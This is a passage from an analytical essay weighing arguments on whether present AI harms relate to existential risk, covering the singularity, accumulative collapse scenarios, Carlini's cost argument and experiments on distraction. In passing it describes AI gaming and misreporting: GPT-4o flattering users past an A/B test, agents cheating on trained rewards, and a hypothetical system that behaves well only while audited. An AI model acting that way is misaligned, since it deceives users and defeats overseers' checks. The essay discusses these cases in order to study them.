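Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have moved to a weaker version. *Rebooting the singularity* argues that this version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend, and that there is evidence for strong growth in machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change models enough in a short time to matter for safety. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast fits the weaker version, but it is evidence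 of one speed-up and doesn't show that speed-ups will compound.

If Thorstad is right, AI is unlikely to become superintelligent suddenly, but it might still do so gradually. His argument doesn't apply to a hospital risk score, which can keep ranking patients by cost without ever improving itself.

According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that learning a model of human cognition from examples, even approximately, is NP-hard without additional assumptions about the class of models. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists think none exists. If the only method were to try all 2ⁿ combinations of *n* yes-or-no settings, a computer that tried a billion a second would need about one second for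 30 settings and 40 trillion years for 100.

If the theorem applies to the way companies build AI, they cannot in practice produce human-like intelligence by training systems on examples of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that anything companies build in the near future will be at best a decoy. Critics reply that the proof is about a much harder task, which is building a system that can learn arbitrary patterns from examples. They argue that human behaviour is highly structured, which may make it easier to learn. They accept that someone could try to prove a version of the theorem that takes this structure into account.

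The theorem is also about systems that think like people. Chess programs beat every human player without thinking like one, and a system might outdo people at many other tasks without doing so either. A decoy can also flatter its users without thinking like a person, as GPT-4o did.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect it to transform society, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it. They also think greater intelligence does not automatically give a system power over the world. If they are right, a sudden takeover is very unlikely, and people will have time to notice problems and fix them. Their view may be weakest when applied to AI research, because an AI company can adopt its own tools much faster than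 a hospital can, and METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic has done so.

Unlike the arguments about self-improvement and NP-hardness, the argument about slow adoption also bears on the near-term case, because a flawed system that spreads slowly affects fewer people before someone corrects it. But adoption is sometimes fast. ChatGPT had half a billion weekly users within two and a half years of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter more than the catastrophes people usually associate with superintelligence.

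Other sceptics doubt only that superintelligence is near. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also claimed there was no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. In August 2026, agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 were beating human researchers' proposals for correcting alignment failures.

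### How harms could accumulate

Brookings accepts that narrow systems can be misaligned but considers the results "limited in scope" even when they are dire. That is true of many failures individually. A bad risk score, for example, harms patients but does not bring down a power grid. But Kasirzadeh thinks the failures may combine.

She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as the paperclip scenario, with an accumulative one. In the second, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. A country might cope with a week of blackouts if its hospitals, banks and newspapers were working and people trusted them, but not if they were all already failing.

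Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which five kinds of harm have built up:

- AI assistants and recommender systems have filled public debate with personalised propaganda and convincing fakes.
- Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack infrastructure, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens.
- Governments, including democratic ones, watch their citizens constantly, and trust has eroded.
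- Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.
- Constant data collection and automated profiling have worn away people's rights to privacy, free expression and fair treatment.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that automated trading had already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Small faults in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications become serious under the strain. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, in a collapse that no single system caused.

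One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that crises can spread fast, but it gives little evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because societies recovered from it. A collapse followed by recovery would be terrible, but it would not be an existential catastrophe.

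She also answers the complaint that nobody can predict such complex chains of events. Regulators could watch for warning signs in each sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they track risks to the whole banking system. Researchers could test the idea with simulations. Until they do, it is hard to say how likely such a collapse is. If the scenario needs six steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 1.6% chance of happening. But other chains could lead to the same collapse, so its total probability could be higher.

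Much of the scenario also involves misuse, with people designing the pathogens, spying on their citizens and hijacking the devices. The AI systems of 2040 in the scenario are far more capable than a hospital risk score, since they handle their own maintenance, optimisation and creative development. The scenario therefore gives some reason to think that AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without superintelligence, but much less reason to think that crude misaligned systems could cause one by themselves.

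*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that existing and near-term AI could be an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without necessarily being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead them to use nuclear or biological weapons. If there were a 20% chance of such a war and a 5% chance that it would end in an existential catastrophe, war would contribute one percentage point of existential risk. If rivalry over AI raised the chance of war to 30%, the contribution would rise to 1.5 points, even if no AI system ever attacked anyone.

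Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen look for effects like this in relations between states, companies and citizens. Two states that believe they are in an AI arms race may neglect safety, invest in autonomous weapons and stop cooperating on other dangers. Large technology companies can pressure governments. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Surveillance gives states more power over their citizens.

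These effects are real, but some fall far short of extinction. The Australian dispute, for example, ended in an agreement. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also say little about how AI could reduce existential risk, and they don't try to estimate AI's net effect on that risk.

### Whether people would correct the harm in time

In January 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo raised the question of net effects in response to a scenario by Paul Christiano. In that scenario, systems that pursue easily measured goals gradually gain more influence over the future than human intentions have. For example, a system meant to reduce crime might reduce reported crime instead.

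Ngo expected powerful narrow systems to improve humanity's ability to steer its future. Google's search engine mostly optimises for easily measured quantities, yet it has given people far better access to information. He also expected people to restrict uses of AI that were clearly doing great harm, and thought that an unprecedented harm would attract unprecedented support for stopping it. Hiding such a harm from surveys, researchers and political opponents would require reasoning about as general as a human's. But developers could probably teach a system that general to pursue vaguer and better goals instead of a crude metric.

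Christiano replied that he had never assumed the systems would be narrow. He meant systems that understood the world well and that people had selected by trial and error without understanding how they worked. He agreed that people might benefit enormously from them, but he worried that human reasoning, which is now almost the only thing steering the future, would lose influence relative to machine reasoning. Ngo later removed his objection from one version of his essay because Christiano had not meant narrow, non-agentic systems. Christiano's scenario is therefore not an example of narrow AI causing a catastrophe, and Ngo's doubts about what narrow systems could do remain largely unanswered.

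Christiano and Ngo also discussed Facebook's news feed, which Christiano thought steered the future towards polarization only in the weak sense that a toaster steers it towards toast. He thought A/B testing came closer to steering the future, because extending the tests to more users and longer periods would push the world towards whatever they measured. But he agreed with Ngo that this could not determine the distant future unless a system could generalise to periods much longer than the tests. So DialecticEel's crude programs can do harm for as long as people run them, but they can't secure lasting control.

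Part of the disagreement was about how people would notice that something was wrong. Developers need feedback that is quick and easy to collect when they train a system, but once it is in use they can run checks that take more time and effort. Ngo expected those checks to expose systems that had only learned to score well in training. Christiano expected the checks to resemble the training feedback more closely, because developers try to build systems that do well on both. In that case, a system could pass every check and still not do what people wanted.

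The cases support both of them. Comparing the hospital's risk score with patients' illnesses exposed its fault, while OpenAI's A/B test did not detect GPT-4o's flattery and users had to point it out. In both cases, people found the fault when they judged the system by something it had not been trained to improve, and neither system did anything to stop them from finding it.

### Cheaper harm

In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), Carlini argues that AI will do harm largely because it is efficient. Carlini, a security researcher, wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. In 2019 he went to a dinner at OpenAI to argue that people were worrying too much about GPT-2, an early language model. He was right that it was harmless, but it was harmless only because it was incompetent, and he now thinks the people who worried about later models had the better argument.

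Carlini's main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster researches a victim and then pretends to be someone the victim trusts. Preparing one attack can take a person hours or days and cost hundreds of dollars. Suppose it costs $300, and one target in a hundred loses $10,000. The average return is $100, so the fraudster loses $200 per attempt. If a model can prepare an equally convincing message for $3, the fraudster makes $97 per attempt. The fraud becomes profitable even though the model is no better at deceiving people, and the fraudster can try it on a million people. Carlini estimated that models had become about 100 times cheaper in three years.

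Surveillance is similarly limited because governments can already collect far more information than their staff can read. Carlini fears that models will read it for them. A human employee might refuse to take part or tell a journalist, but a model may do neither.

He ranks these harms by how capable AI must be to cause them. Large-scale phishing needs models hardly better than those of early 2025, mass surveillance needs slightly better ones, and mass unemployment needs much better ones. He put the chance of US unemployment rising above 10% within five years at 10% or more if nobody intervened. The harm he calls "Doom", which includes human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's autonomy, needs the most capable AI.

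Carlini concludes that Doom is less likely than the other harms and would come after them. This is a good argument if AI improves gradually, since any world that reached Doom would have passed through the earlier stages. He admits that the argument fails if a model becomes superhuman within days or weeks of becoming generally capable. Governments might also have years of warning and still do nothing.

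Phishing and surveillance are mostly misuse, because the model does what its user wants. But the low cost of automation also makes misalignment worse. A hospital could not pay a specialist to assess every patient, so it used a program that could score them all, and the program's badly chosen target affected every patient it scored.

### Whether warnings about extinction distract people

Carlini would like people who fear extinction and people who work on present harms to stop fighting each other. Some people in the second group think talk of extinction harmfully draws attention away from existing problems. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a Nature editorial that made this complaint, and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

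Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed mainly in content.

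The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 points in June. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's views of immediate harms.

| Question about immediate harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI capable of causing them? | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
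| How likely are they? | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| How large would their impact be? | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they corrected for the likelihood that some would appear true by chance. After the correction, only the February rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The drop of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

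This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or job losses. The experiments could not show what years of such headlines do, or how the headlines affect institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A government could spend its whole AI budget on preventing extinction even if its citizens remained just as worried about their jobs.

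There is not much evidence that this happens either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the complaint into steps. Talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment in AI, and the hype would then have to distract people from present harms. As a simpler explanation for the first step, the paper suggests that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction.

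Campaigners may have a practical reason to talk about present harms anyway. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested such messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for organisations that try to influence opinion or policy on AI, so they have a professional interest in what persuades people. A message can persuade people without describing the greatest danger.

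### Whether present harm is evidence about superintelligence

Three claims need to be kept separate: that misaligned systems do harm now, that people can discuss this harm without mentioning superintelligence, and that the harm is evidence of what a superintelligence would do. People who accept one of these claims often assume that they must therefore accept or reject the others.

The claim that harm is happening now depends on evidence about particular systems, which is strong for the hospital risk score and weaker for social media feeds. The claim that people can discuss the harm without referring to superintelligence needs only the four premises, which could all be true even if superintelligence were impossible.

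Present harm is evidence about superintelligence only if there is reason to think that whatever caused the harm would also affect a far more capable system. The hospital score is very weak evidence, since optimists and pessimists about superintelligence would both expect a program trained to predict cost to do so. The cheating by OpenAI's agents is better evidence, because training had rewarded that kind of behaviour and developers may well train more capable systems in similar ways.

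Even then, one failure should not change anyone's mind very much. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a superintelligence built with present methods would be dangerously misaligned. They would expect to see agents cheat like this with a probability of 60% if that is true and 40% if it is false. After seeing it, they should raise their estimate to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 27%.

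By the same reasoning, good behaviour should lower the estimate if optimists expected it more confidently than pessimists did, as Mechanize's founders rightly insist.

A successful correction is also limited evidence. The manufacturer of the hospital score reduced the score's bias by changing its target, and the program did not resist the change. Brookings hopes that work on present misalignment will provide clues to more distant dangers, and Carlini hopes that policies against near-term harms can be extended to prevent Doom. Independent audits and incident reports might well carry over, but they would be much less useful against a system that could recognise an audit and behave well until it was over.
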